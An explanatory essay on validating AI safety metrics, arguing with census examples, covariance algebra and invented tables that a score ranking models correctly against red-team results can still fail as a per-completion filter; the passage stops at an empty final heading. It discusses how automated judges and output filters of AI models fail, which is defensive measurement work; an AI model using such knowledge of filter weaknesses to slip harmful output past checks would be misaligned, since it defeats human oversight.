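# Why a metric that ranks models correctly can fail on individual prompts

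## What it means to validate a safety metric

A safety metric automatically scores the text that a language model receives or produces, with higher scores meant to indicate more harm. Developers want such scores because a deployed model writes far more than any staff could read. Before anyone relies on a metric, someone has to validate it by gathering evidence that the score rises with the harm it is meant to measure. This evidence often comes from comparing models and finding that those with higher average scores also do worse when testers attack them.

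Suppose a laboratory samples 1,000 completions from each of ten models, where a completion is one sampled response to one prompt. It scores every completion with the metric and averages the scores for each model. A red team, a group of people or programs that tries to provoke harmful output, attacks the same ten models and counts its successes. Ranking the models by average score gives the same order as ranking them by successful attacks. An engineer then proposes using the metric in the product to block every completion that scores above some threshold.

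The agreement between the rankings supports using the metric to compare models, but it has very little bearing on the engineer's use, which is detecting harmful completions. Comparing models informs decisions about whole models, such as which one to release or whether last month's training run made things worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang and Han, 2026) starts with such a decision, in which a developer compares models for an agent on a single safety score. Detecting harmful completions informs decisions about single pieces of text, such as whether to block an answer or send it to a human reviewer. When models are compared over 1,000 completions, scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out, so a metric may misjudge a great many completions and still rank the models correctly. A filter acts on each score separately, so an error on one completion can't offset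 an error on another.

### Models, prompts and samples

Each row of the invented data below is one completion. Models A and B each answer the same two prompts twice, and a judge, which can be a person or a program, labels every completion as harmful or not.

| Model | Prompt | Sample | Metric score | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | harmless |
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | harmless |
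| A | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | harmful |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | harmless |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | harmless |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | harmful |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | harmful |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | harmful |

Validating a metric at the model level means checking whether it identifies the worse model. This metric does, since A averages 0.20 and gave one harmful answer in four, while B averages 0.60 and gave three in four.

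Validating a metric at the prompt level means testing whether it identifies which prompts break a given model. Prompt 2 broke model A half the time and prompt 1 never did, yet A's average score is 0.20 on both.

At the level of samples, the question is which of several answers to the same prompt is the harmful one. A's two answers to prompt 2 have the same score, so the metric is no help there either. (A metric that reads only the prompt can never work at this level, since every answer to the prompt inherits the same score.)

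In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected a real table of this shape. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, giving 70,080 rows. The 20 answers came from five random seeds at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The results vary at all three levels. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and Qwen3 8B 92.5%. The models consistently refused most prompts, but they complied with requests for copyrighted material in 45.9% of answers. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the judge did not give all 20 answers the same label. Some of that variation comes from mixing temperatures and some from inconsistency in the judge. But even at the highest temperature alone, the label changed across the five seeds for between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts.

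A model's average success rate can hide nearly all of the variation between individual prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran 100 malicious prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the probability of success varied far more between prompts as the temperature rose.

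Some metrics give each model a single score. Wang and Han, for example, scored each model's knowledge using two question sets, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Every row for model A in the table above would have the same score, so no threshold could separate A's harmful answer from its harmless ones, even if the scores ranked the models perfectly by their red-team results.

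### Red-team results, judges and the basic measures

A red-team result reduces an adversarial test to one number per model, usually the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues define this rate as the fraction of attacks that the judge counted as successful, but studies differ in what they include in the fraction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that the attempt budget and the stopping rule determine whether the figure describes a single attempt, success at any point in a series, or the time to the first success. If one of 20 attempts at the same harmful goal succeeds, the model's rate is 5% when calculated over attempts and 100% when calculated over goals.

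Judges make mistakes too, and their errors carry over into any validation that uses their labels. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the verdict that would result from applying the success criteria flawlessly, and only the latter is of real interest. Larsen had two language models judge the same answers from two of the four models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62.

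Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. In the opening case, the Spearman correlation between average scores and red-team results is exactly 1. This is a between-model correlation, so its sample size is ten models, no matter how many thousands of completions went into the averages.

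A developer can't assume that a safety metric even ranks models correctly, because published between-model correlations range from strong to near zero. After adjusting for the knowledge score, Wang and Han found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm, which scores agents' compliance with harmful requests, and a separate test that used jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get round a model's refusals). *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.044 between an average of nine static safety tests and a benchmark that generates new adversarial prompts.

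Detection needs other measures, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful completion scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the invented table, model A's harmful answer scores 0.20 and its harmless answers score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The harmful answer scores higher than one harmless answer, ties with another and scores lower than the third, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B's AUROC is also 0.5. The metric therefore ranks the two models correctly but does no better than guessing at telling harmful answers from harmless ones within either model.

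Pooling all eight rows raises the AUROC to 0.75, but only because B's answers have higher scores and are more often harmful. A good AUROC over a mixture of models is therefore weak evidence that a filter would work on any one of them, which matters because a filter usually runs on a single model.

A filter also needs a threshold. Suppose it blocks every completion that scores above 0.55. It then blocks three completions, all from B, and two of them are harmful. The true positive rate is the share of harmful completions that the filter flags, here two of four. The false positive rate is the share of harmless completions that it flags, here one of four. Precision is the share of flagged completions that are harmful, here two of three. It can fall very low when harm is rare, even if the other two rates stay the same. These rates don't show that the filter blocked B's only harmless completion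 and let through A's only harmful one.

### Robinson's census figures

Sociologists have long drawn conclusions about individuals from data about groups. In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* reviewed well-known studies of voting, delinquency and birth rates, all of which correlated the averages or percentages of areas. Robinson remarked that the obvious purpose of each study was to learn about individuals. The researchers used correlations for areas because they had none for individuals, and they did not mention the substitution.

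Robinson tested the substitution on data from the 1930 United States census, which allowed both calculations for 97.3 million people aged ten and over. He correlated illiteracy with race, and then with foreign birth, across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine groups of states.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
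| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the individual and division-level correlations at least have the same sign. Although illiteracy was 16.3% among Black Americans and 2.7% among white Americans, the individual correlation is modest because five in six Black Americans were literate and most illiterate people were white. A reader who had only the data for the nine divisions would have thought that race almost entirely determined whether a person could read.

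Birthplace is the more alarming case because the correlation changes sign between individuals and states. Among the foreign-born, 9.9% were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, so being foreign-born correlated positively with illiteracy. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Someone working from the state figures alone would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

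Robinson traced the problem to information that percentages leave out. New England had 6.7 million residents, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate, so its point on the graph is 1.1% Black and 3.6% illiterate. That point would be the same whether none or all of the 76,000 were illiterate. The true number was about 4,000, which could be found only by counting individuals. The correlation between areas can be calculated from the totals, but the correlation between individuals also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate.

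Robinson said that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. He accepted that the two could be equal in theory, and he gave an equation relating both to the correlations within each area, but he thought ordinary data came nowhere near meeting the conditions for equality.

In 2011 the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the birthplace correlation for states should have been −0.46. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, calls the errors small and says they don't weaken Robinson's warning.

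Robinson called a correlation between areas "ecological". In 1958 another sociologist, Hanan Selvin, gave the name "ecological fallacy" to the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. Kurz also borrows an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker that is closer to repeated samples from one model. People who type fast make fewer typos than people who type slowly, probably because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more typos when typing faster. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. Speed and typos had a correlation of about −0.7 between typists, while the correlations within single typists clustered around +0.3.

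The engineer's proposal is an ecological fallacy, with models in place of states and completions in place of residents. The metric may still be an excellent detector, but the ranking of ten models doesn't show that.

### What group data can establish

Later researchers thought that readers had applied Robinson's lesson too broadly. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, in an article from Harvard Medical School, complains that people took Robinson to mean that only individual data were worth analysing. If the question is about groups, a correlation between group averages may be the right measure. A laboratory deciding which of its ten models to release has a question about groups, so the between-model correlation is directly relevant.

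Groups can also have effects that their members' characteristics don't explain. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed 1930 census data with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates variation among states and among individuals separately. The states' racial and immigrant make-up did not explain their differences in illiteracy. School segregation laws in some states had strong effects, especially on Black residents. An analysis of individuals that ignored their states would have missed this, an error Subramanian and colleagues call the individualistic fallacy.

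The reverse of the engineer's mistake is to assume that a safety metric that detects harmful completions within each model will also rank the models correctly. A metric might detect harmful completions quite well within every model but also add a few points for length. It will then rank harmless models as dangerous if their completions are long. Detection and ranking therefore need separate tests.

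*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives a condition under which group data can reveal what individuals do. In an election, support for a candidate among white voters must not depend on how many white voters live in the area, and likewise for every other group, at least once the analyst has adjusted for known differences between areas. The paper's example is George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 on a segregationist platform. The condition failed in North Carolina because white voters backed Wallace more heavily where more Black people lived. Counties with larger Black populations gave him more votes, which could be misread as a sign that Black voters preferred him. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him. In South Carolina, counties with larger Black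 populations gave Wallace fewer votes, so the same method of inference would have been roughly right, by luck.

Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested a range of statistical remedies on data sets where the true individual answers are known. All the remedies tended to overestimate how much voters divide by race.

The engineer's filter would meet this condition if a flagged completion were equally likely to be harmful whether it came from a model that draws many flags or one that draws few, and if the same were true of unflagged completions. There is little reason to expect this when different teams trained the models in different ways, and it is almost impossible to check with only ten pairs of averages. Checking it requires labeling individual completions and comparing the labels with the scores separately for each model.

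## Separate the correlation between models from the correlation within them

Suppose someone labels every completion from several models and computes one correlation between score and harm, ignoring which model wrote each completion. Like the pooled AUROC of the invented table, this correlation mixes differences between models with differences among each model's own completions. Splitting the covariance into between-model and within-model parts shows how much each contributes.

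### Splitting the covariance

Covariance is correlation before rescaling. It is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Let x be a completion's score and y its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The deviation of a score from the overall mean has two parts:

x − overall mean = (x − model's mean) + (model's mean − overall mean)

The label splits in the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives four products, and averaging over all completions removes two of them. These are the mixed products, in which a deviation inside a model multiplies a deviation of the model's mean. They come to zero because a model's mean is the same for all its completions, and the deviations around it sum to zero. What remains is

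total covariance = between-model covariance + within-model covariance

This is arithmetic and holds for any data, provided each model is weighted by its number of completions. Variance splits in the same way. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, uses the split to work out how large the error is when epidemiologists compare populations instead of individuals.

In the invented table of models A and B, all the covariance comes from differences between the models. Across the eight completions, the mean score is 0.40, half the labels are harmful, and the total covariance is 0.05. Model A's mean score is 0.20 below the overall mean and its share of harmful labels is 0.25 below the overall share, while model B's are above by the same amounts. The between-model covariance is therefore 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which equals the total, so the within-model covariance is zero.

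### From covariances to correlations

Let η² (eta squared) be the share of a quantity's variance that lies between models, with η_x² for the scores and η_y² for the labels. The standard deviation of the model averages is then η times the overall standard deviation, and the standard deviation inside models is √(1 − η²) times the overall one. Dividing the split covariance by the two overall standard deviations gives

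pooled r = r_between × η_x × η_y + r_within × √(1 − η_x²) × √(1 − η_y²)

Here r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each model's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels. Robinson's equation is the same relation, solved for the correlation between areas.

Suppose 20% of the variance in scores and 5% of the variance in harm lie between models. Suppose also that models' mean scores correlate strongly with their mean harm (r_between = 0.95), but score and harm are uncorrelated within each model (r_within = 0). Then η_x is 0.447 and η_y is 0.224, their product is 0.10, and the pooled correlation is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The metric ranks models very well but has almost no correlation with harm across completions.

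In this example, r_between has a weight of 0.10 in the pooled correlation and r_within has a weight of 0.87, so a within-model correlation of just 0.11 would add as much to the pooled figure as the near-perfect ranking does. The equation can also be solved for r_within. If a paper reported a pooled correlation of 0.30 with the same shares and the same r_between, r_within would be (0.30 − 0.095) / 0.87, or about 0.24.

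Even large differences between models produce a between-model share of only about 5%, which is the share for harm. In Larsen's data, the refusal rates of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B differ by 14 percentage points. If each answer counts only as a refusal or a non-refusal, that gap accounts for about 4% of the variance in the two models' answers, and the other 96% is variance among each model's own answers.

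### Why averages correlate so strongly

Averages correlate strongly because averaging shrinks the variation within models and leaves the differences between models intact. Suppose only 1% of the variance in a metric's scores lies between models, so that the variance is 1 between models and 99 within them. A single score then has a variance of 100, of which 1 reflects the model, so its correlation with the model's true mean is √(1/100), or 0.10. In an average of 1,000 scores, the variance within the model shrinks to 99/1,000, or about 0.1, and the correlation rises to √(1/1.1), or about 0.95.

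The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes when it is lengthened. If a share ρ of the variance in single scores lies between models, the share for averages of n scores per model is nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The square root of that share is the correlation between a model's average score and its true mean.

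| Scores in the average | Correlation with the model's true mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

Suppose the models' true average scores correlate perfectly with their true harm rates, but the score is unrelated to harm within each model. If differences between models account for 1% of the variance in scores and 5% of the variance in harm, model averages over 1,000 completions each would correlate at about 0.94. The pooled correlation over single completions would be 0.02.

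Averaging doesn't change the correlation when the groups don't really differ. In *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*, Li (2025) derives that when groups are just collections of independent individuals and both averages come from the same sample, the averages correlate exactly as strongly as the individual values do. If you split one model's completions at random into groups of 1,000, the group averages would therefore show the within-model correlation, apart from chance variation.

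The result changes when the two averages come from separate samples. Li simulated 200 groups in which the slope relating outcome to exposure was 1.00. The slope between group averages was also 1.00 when Li averaged over everyone, but it fell to 0.73 when Li took each average from its own random sample of 75% of the group. Many people were in only one of the two samples, so the averages included their exposure or their outcome but not both.

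Red-team validations are an extreme case of separate samples. In the opening example, no completion contributed to both the laboratory's average scores and the red team's count of successes, so the relation between score and harm within a model has no direct effect on the correlation between those averages and counts.

Random mistakes by a metric also affect the two levels differently. In a hypothetical example from Webster, exposure to some hazard raises the risk of disease from 10% to 80% in each of two groups. Webster then misclassifies a fifth of the exposed people as unexposed and a fifth of the unexposed as exposed. The apparent difference in risk falls from 70 percentage points to 31 in one group and 20 in the other. The groups' average exposures change from 20% and 90% to 32% and 74%. These averages are closer together, but the same formula applies to every group, so the order of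 any number of groups and the correlation between their averages would not change. By the same reasoning, a filter that makes random errors at equal rates on every model becomes worse at finding harmful completions but, given enough completions, ranks the models as well as before.

The correlation between groups also depends on how the groups are drawn. ReStore's *Further Readings*, from an online archive of research-methods teaching material, correlates unemployment with the non-white share of the population across 16 areas and gets 0.06. Merging the same areas into four gives 0.54 with one set of boundaries and 0.68 with another. Similarly, two analysts may report quite different between-model correlations from the same completions if one treats every version of a model as a separate model and the other merges the versions into families.

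### Neither correlation limits the other

A between-model correlation of 0.95 is compatible with any within-model correlation from −1 to +1. Suppose a model has an average score of 0.60 and a harm rate of 25%. If each harmful completion scores 0.63 and each harmless one scores 0.59, the average is 0.60, and a threshold of 0.61 catches every harmful completion with no false alarms. If the harmful completions instead score 0.57 and the harmless ones 0.61, the average is still 0.60, but a filter that flags high scores would flag the harmless completions instead of the harmful ones. The scores of every model that produces both kinds of completion could be rearranged this way without changing the between-model correlation, because each model's average would stay the same.

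*Bats, bugs, and babies* gives a numerical example with 16 individuals in four groups. The group averages of two variables correlate at 0.998, while the individual values, pooled across groups, correlate at −0.072. The article presents this as a case of no correlation among individuals. That is true of the pooled values, but splitting the covariance shows a correlation of −0.94 within the groups. The strong positive relation between groups and the strong negative relation within them nearly cancel, so a pooled correlation near zero doesn't rule out a strong correlation within groups.

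In real data, too, the correlation between groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation within them. *Mind the level*, a critique of two studies that compared nations, discusses a reported correlation of −0.50 between nations' religiosity and their life satisfaction. Meta-analyses of individuals, however, find that more religious people are more satisfied. In the same national data, richer nations had somewhat higher suicide rates, although poorer neighborhoods have higher rates almost everywhere.

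### When evidence about models carries down to completions

These examples show that the levels can disagree, but not that they usually do for safety metrics. Firebaugh gave the main condition for a between-model result to also hold for completions in *A Rule for Inferring Individual-Level Relationships from Aggregate Data* (1978). The group's average must have no effect on the outcome once the individual's own score is held fixed. Kuriwaki and McCartan's condition for voters rests on the same idea.

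The condition is easiest to see in an equation. Suppose that

probability of harm = a + b × completion's score + c × model's average score

Inside one model the average is a constant, so the slope relating score to harm is b. Averaging the equation over all of a model's completions gives

harm rate = a + (b + c) × model's average score

The slope across models is therefore b + c. Firebaugh's condition is that c is zero, in which case the two slopes are equal.

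Under Firebaugh's condition, two completions that both score 0.40 are equally likely to be harmful, even if one comes from a model that averages 0.20 and the other from a model that averages 0.60. This condition could easily fail if the metric responds to alarming vocabulary and some models explain their refusals at length, naming the dangers. A score of 0.40 from one of those models may be a careful refusal, while the same score from a terser model may be a harmful answer.

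Some differences between models don't break the condition. Firebaugh's *Assessing Group Effects* treats the effect of a group's average as a special case of the whole group effect, which covers everything about a group that individual scores leave unexplained. If a model is more harmful than its scores suggest for reasons unrelated to its average score, it adds scatter to the plot of model averages without systematically tilting the line. With only ten models, though, a few such models can tilt it by chance.

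The equation also assumes that the slope b is the same in every model. Webster gives an example in which exposure raises risk from 10% to 20% in one group and from 10% to 60% in another. The second group has fewer exposed people (40% against 50%) but a higher average risk (30% against 15%), because exposure has a larger effect there. The line through the two averages therefore slopes steeply down, as if exposure protected people, even though it is harmful in both groups. According to Webster, the simplest safe case is one in which every group has the same slope and the same baseline risk.

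Even when all this holds, the slope is the same within models as between them, but the correlation can differ. In the worked example, differences between models account for 20% of the variance in scores and 5% of the variance in harm, so a between-model correlation of 0.95 would imply a within-model correlation of about 0.44. The metric would still be useful, but far less so than 0.95 suggests.

The same algebra gives a quick check on whether the slopes are equal. If they are, the pooled correlation must be r_between × η_y / η_x. For the metric with only 1% of its variance between models, this comes to 0.95 × 0.224 / 0.10, or about 2.1. No correlation can exceed 1, so the slopes of that metric can't be equal. The check needs individual scores but not individual labels, because each model's harm rate p fixes the variance of its labels at p(1 − p). The scores and harm rates must describe the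 same completions, which attack success rates usually don't. A result of 1 or less does little to show that the slopes are equal.

The best reason to believe that the condition holds is a causal mechanism that works the same way at both levels. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* mentions asbestos, which can cause disease only in people who were exposed. A neighborhood with more asbestos has more disease because more of its residents breathed it in. A metric that detects working instructions for a dangerous act might work the same way. An answer containing the instructions is harmful whichever model wrote it, and a model that gives them more often has a higher harm rate for that reason alone.

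If something else also connects scores with harm across models, a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that the correlation will hold within each model. *Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* attributes disagreement between levels to effects of the group itself and to confounding that differs by level. Safety training is an obvious confounder. A laboratory's newer models may use a milder tone and refuse more harmful requests because the same round of training changed both. A metric that is sensitive to tone would then rank the models well. Training is constant within one model, so the correlation it created across models may vanish there.

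*The individualistic fallacy* also disputes the common belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than associations among groups. This is a reasonable point about the causes of disease, since confounding can distort individual data too. But it matters little to the engineer, who needs the filter's scores to predict harm, whatever the cause.

A high between-model correlation should still raise one's expectation that a metric detects harm, but how much depends on how easily a poor detector could have produced the same ranking. As an invented example, suppose an engineer gives a new metric an even chance of being a good detector. Suppose also that 90% of good detectors and 40% of poor ones would rank ten models well. After seeing a good ranking, the engineer should raise the probability from 50% to 69%. But if the ten models are successive releases from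 one laboratory, almost anything that changed steadily over time will rank them well. If 80% of poor detectors would do so, the probability rises only to 53%.

### Why the averages can't settle it

An engineer can't test Firebaugh's condition using the models' averages. *Recovering Individual Data in the Presence of Group and Individual Effects* (Iversen, 1973) shows that an effect of individual characteristics alone and an effect of the group alone each produce a straight line through the group averages.

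Suppose a filter flags 20%, 40% and 80% of the completions of three models, whose harm rates are 20%, 30% and 50%. If we plot harm rate against flag rate, the three points lie exactly on a line. At least three different filters could have produced these flag rates.

| Completions flagged | Model's harm rate | Good filter: harm among flagged / unflagged | Useless filter: flagged / unflagged | Backward filter: flagged / unflagged |
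|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 4% / 24% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% / 10% | 30% / 30% | 18% / 38% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 46% / 66% |

The good filter meets Firebaugh's condition. In every model, flagged completions are six times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones. With the useless filter, flagged and unflagged completions from the same model are equally likely to be harmful, and only the model's overall flag rate predicts harm. With the backward filter, flagged completions are 20 percentage points less likely to be harmful than unflagged ones. All three filters produce the same model averages, so each has a between-model correlation of 1.

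Adding more models on the same line wouldn't help, because Iversen's general equation has four unknowns and the averages can determine only three combinations of them. A curve instead of a line would indicate that a flag's effect differs from model to model, and an estimated harm rate below 0% or above 100% would be strong evidence that the assumptions are wrong, but the example above shows neither. An analyst also can't adjust for the models' other differences by giving each model its own baseline in the regression, because with one pair of averages per model, those baselines would use up all the data. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes that group data "identify neither contextual nor individual-level effects".

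Iversen observes that the problem calls for a different kind of data, not more or better observations. Complete counts for even one group can be enough if the other groups follow the same equation. Here that would mean labeling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged completions from the model that had 40% of its completions flagged. With the good filter, about 60 of the flagged completions and 10 of the unflagged ones would be harmful. The numbers would be about 30 and 30 with the useless filter, and about 18 and 38 with the backward filter.

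## Work through five small examples in which the levels disagree

Ordinary causes can produce useless or backward filters, as well as good detectors that rank models wrongly. The five examples below use invented numbers, and each isolates one mechanism.

### A poor judge that ranks models perfectly

An automatic judge that answers only yes or no is a metric with two possible scores. A model's average score is then its flag rate, the share of its completions that the judge calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues derive what this rate measures. Let α (alpha) be the model's true harm rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true and false positive rates. A share α of the completions is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those, which adds TPR × α to the flag rate. The remaining share, 1 − α, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of it by mistake. Therefore

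flag rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Rearranging the right-hand side gives FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, which is a straight line in α. The line slopes upward whenever TPR exceeds FPR, so the models keep their order if the error rates are the same for every model.

Suppose a judge flags 60% of harmful completions and 10% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. Four models write 1,000 completions each.

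| Model | Harmful completions | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 99 | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| B | 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% | 10.9% |
| C | 40 | 24 | 96 | 12% | 20% |
| D | 80 | 48 | 92 | 14% | 34% |

The flag rates rank the models correctly and have a correlation of exactly 1 with the harm rates. The false alarms don't change the ranking because they add nearly the same amount to every model's flag rate, between 9.2 and 9.9 percentage points. But they would make the judge unusable as a filter, since 99 of the 105 completions it flags from model A are harmless. It also misses four of A's ten harmful completions.

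The judge also makes the models look more alike than they are. A and D differ by 7 points in harm but by only 3.5 points in flag rate, because the slope of the line, TPR − FPR (known as Youden's J), is 0.5. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) states the general result for two versions of an agent. If the judge's error rates are the same on both and J is positive, the judged difference is J times the true difference, so it has the correct sign. Even a judge with a TPR of 0.11 and an FPR of 0.10 would rank the models correctly, given enough completions.

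Ranking two models reliably can take many completions. With 1,000 completions per model, chance alone would put A's measured flag rate above B's about a third of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 31,000 completions from each model for the half-point gap between their flag rates to reach two standard errors.

The judge still helps identify harmful completions within a model. Its AUROC is 0.75 on each of the four, and a flagged completion from A is almost six times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one. Precision is low because harm is rare. To reach 50% precision on model A with the same true positive rate, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6%.

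The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a labeler that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless items. If one item in 1,000 breaks the policy, about half of the flags are false, and the measured rate of violations is 90% too high.

Poor precision is easy to find in real red-team data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to red-team attacks, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of them harmful, a precision of 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The sample mixes four models and five kinds of attack, so the precision on any one model could be quite different.

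### A score that only identifies the model

In this example, the score depends only on which model wrote the completion. Every completion from model A scores 0.20 and every completion from model B scores 0.60. Each model writes 1,000 completions, and 10 of A's and 200 of B's are harmful. The AUROC compares every harmful completion with every harmless one, so the pairs fall into four groups according to which model wrote each completion.

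| Harmful completion from | Harmless completion from | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 198,000 | the harmful one |
| A | B | 8,000 | the harmless one |
| A | A | 9,900 | tie |
| B | B | 160,000 | tie |

Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (198,000 + 84,950) / 375,900, or 0.75. Within either model every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50. The yes-or-no judge in the previous example also had an AUROC of 0.75, but it had it within each model and could find six in ten harmful completions, while this score can't identify any. If a paper reports only "AUROC 0.75" and not which pairs were compared, readers can't tell these two metrics apart.

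*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) gives the general formula. Pooled AUROC is an average of the within-group and between-group AUROCs, weighted by the share of harmful–harmless pairs of each kind. In the table, 45% of pairs come from the same model, with an AUROC of 0.50, and 55% come from different models, with an AUROC of 0.96. The weight on same-model pairs shrinks as an evaluator adds models. With 20 equally large and equally harmful models, it would be 5%, and the pooled AUROC would hardly change if the metric went from chance to perfect detection within every model.

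Prompts can inflate a pooled AUROC in the same way. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict whether an AI agent's current attempt at a task will fail. They start with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempt and outputs each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task.

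The gap is just as wide at full scale. Over 80,036 attempts by three models, a predictor that used only the failure rate for each combination of model and task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but within those combinations its AUROC was again 0.50. Predictors that read the first five turns of the attempt reached only 0.54 within combinations. In two of the data sets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compared attempts at different tasks.

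Bulut found something similar with mathematics problems. Published work had reported that a model's internal signals during the first few words of an answer predict whether the answer will be correct. A close reconstruction of one of these predictors had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. It had apparently learned to recognize hard problems. If each problem has only one attempt, the pooled AUROC compares only attempts at different problems, so even a very high value can't show that a predictor distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

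Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two sources of inflation in a data set with 17 models. Predicting from the model's identity alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.568, while predicting from the task's subject and difficulty alone gave 0.826. Someone validating a safety metric should therefore be at least as suspicious of differences between prompts as of differences between models. Computing the AUROC separately for each model removes the inflation from differences between models but not the inflation from differences between prompts.

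Whether that matters depends on the use. A filter that has only learned which prompts are dangerous may still prevent a lot of harm, though it would also block safe answers to those prompts. It would not help choose the safest of several answers to one prompt.

### A score that points the wrong way within every model

This example again uses a metric that responds to alarming vocabulary. If refusals name the danger and harmful answers only carry out the task, harmful completions score lower than refusals within any one model. The example also assumes that the more harmful models write more about danger in everything they produce.

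| Model | Harm rate | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 21 | 11 | 20 |
| B | 20% | 42 | 32 | 40 |
| C | 30% | 63 | 53 | 60 |

The average scores of 20, 40 and 60 rise with the harm rates, and the between-model correlation is 1. Within each model, though, harmful completions score 10 points lower on average than harmless ones. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of about 14. The difference is positive 24% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.24.

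A filter with an AUROC of 0.24 does worse than guessing. If the engineer blocked every completion from model C that scored above 50, the filter would stop 90% of the harmless completions and 62% of the harmful ones. Of the completions that got through, 63% would be harmful, compared with 30% before filtering.

The engineer would not see this in the pooled figures. With equal numbers of completions from each model, the pooled correlation is −0.03 and the pooled AUROC is 0.49, because the positive covariance between models and the negative covariance within them almost cancel. Yet flagging low scores instead of high ones, with a threshold set separately for each model, would give an AUROC of 0.76.

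In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds in every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) gives an example from outside safety. It tested whether a metric could predict how well a language model trained to spot names in one African language would do so in another. The metric measured how similarly the model represents the two languages internally. Across all 396 combinations of model and language pair, the metric's correlation with performance was −0.18, but within the three models it was +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51.

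In this example, the metric worked within each model but was misleading when used to compare models, the opposite of what happened with the danger-word score. The model with the highest average similarity score, 0.035, had the lowest average performance, 0.35. The other two had similarity scores of 0.010 and 0.004 and performance of 0.55 and 0.52. If the researchers had looked only at the pooled data, they would probably have discarded a useful metric. Different models use different internal scales, so a value that is high for one may be low for another. A safety metric computed from a model's internal activity could have the same problem.

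### A good detector that ranks models wrongly

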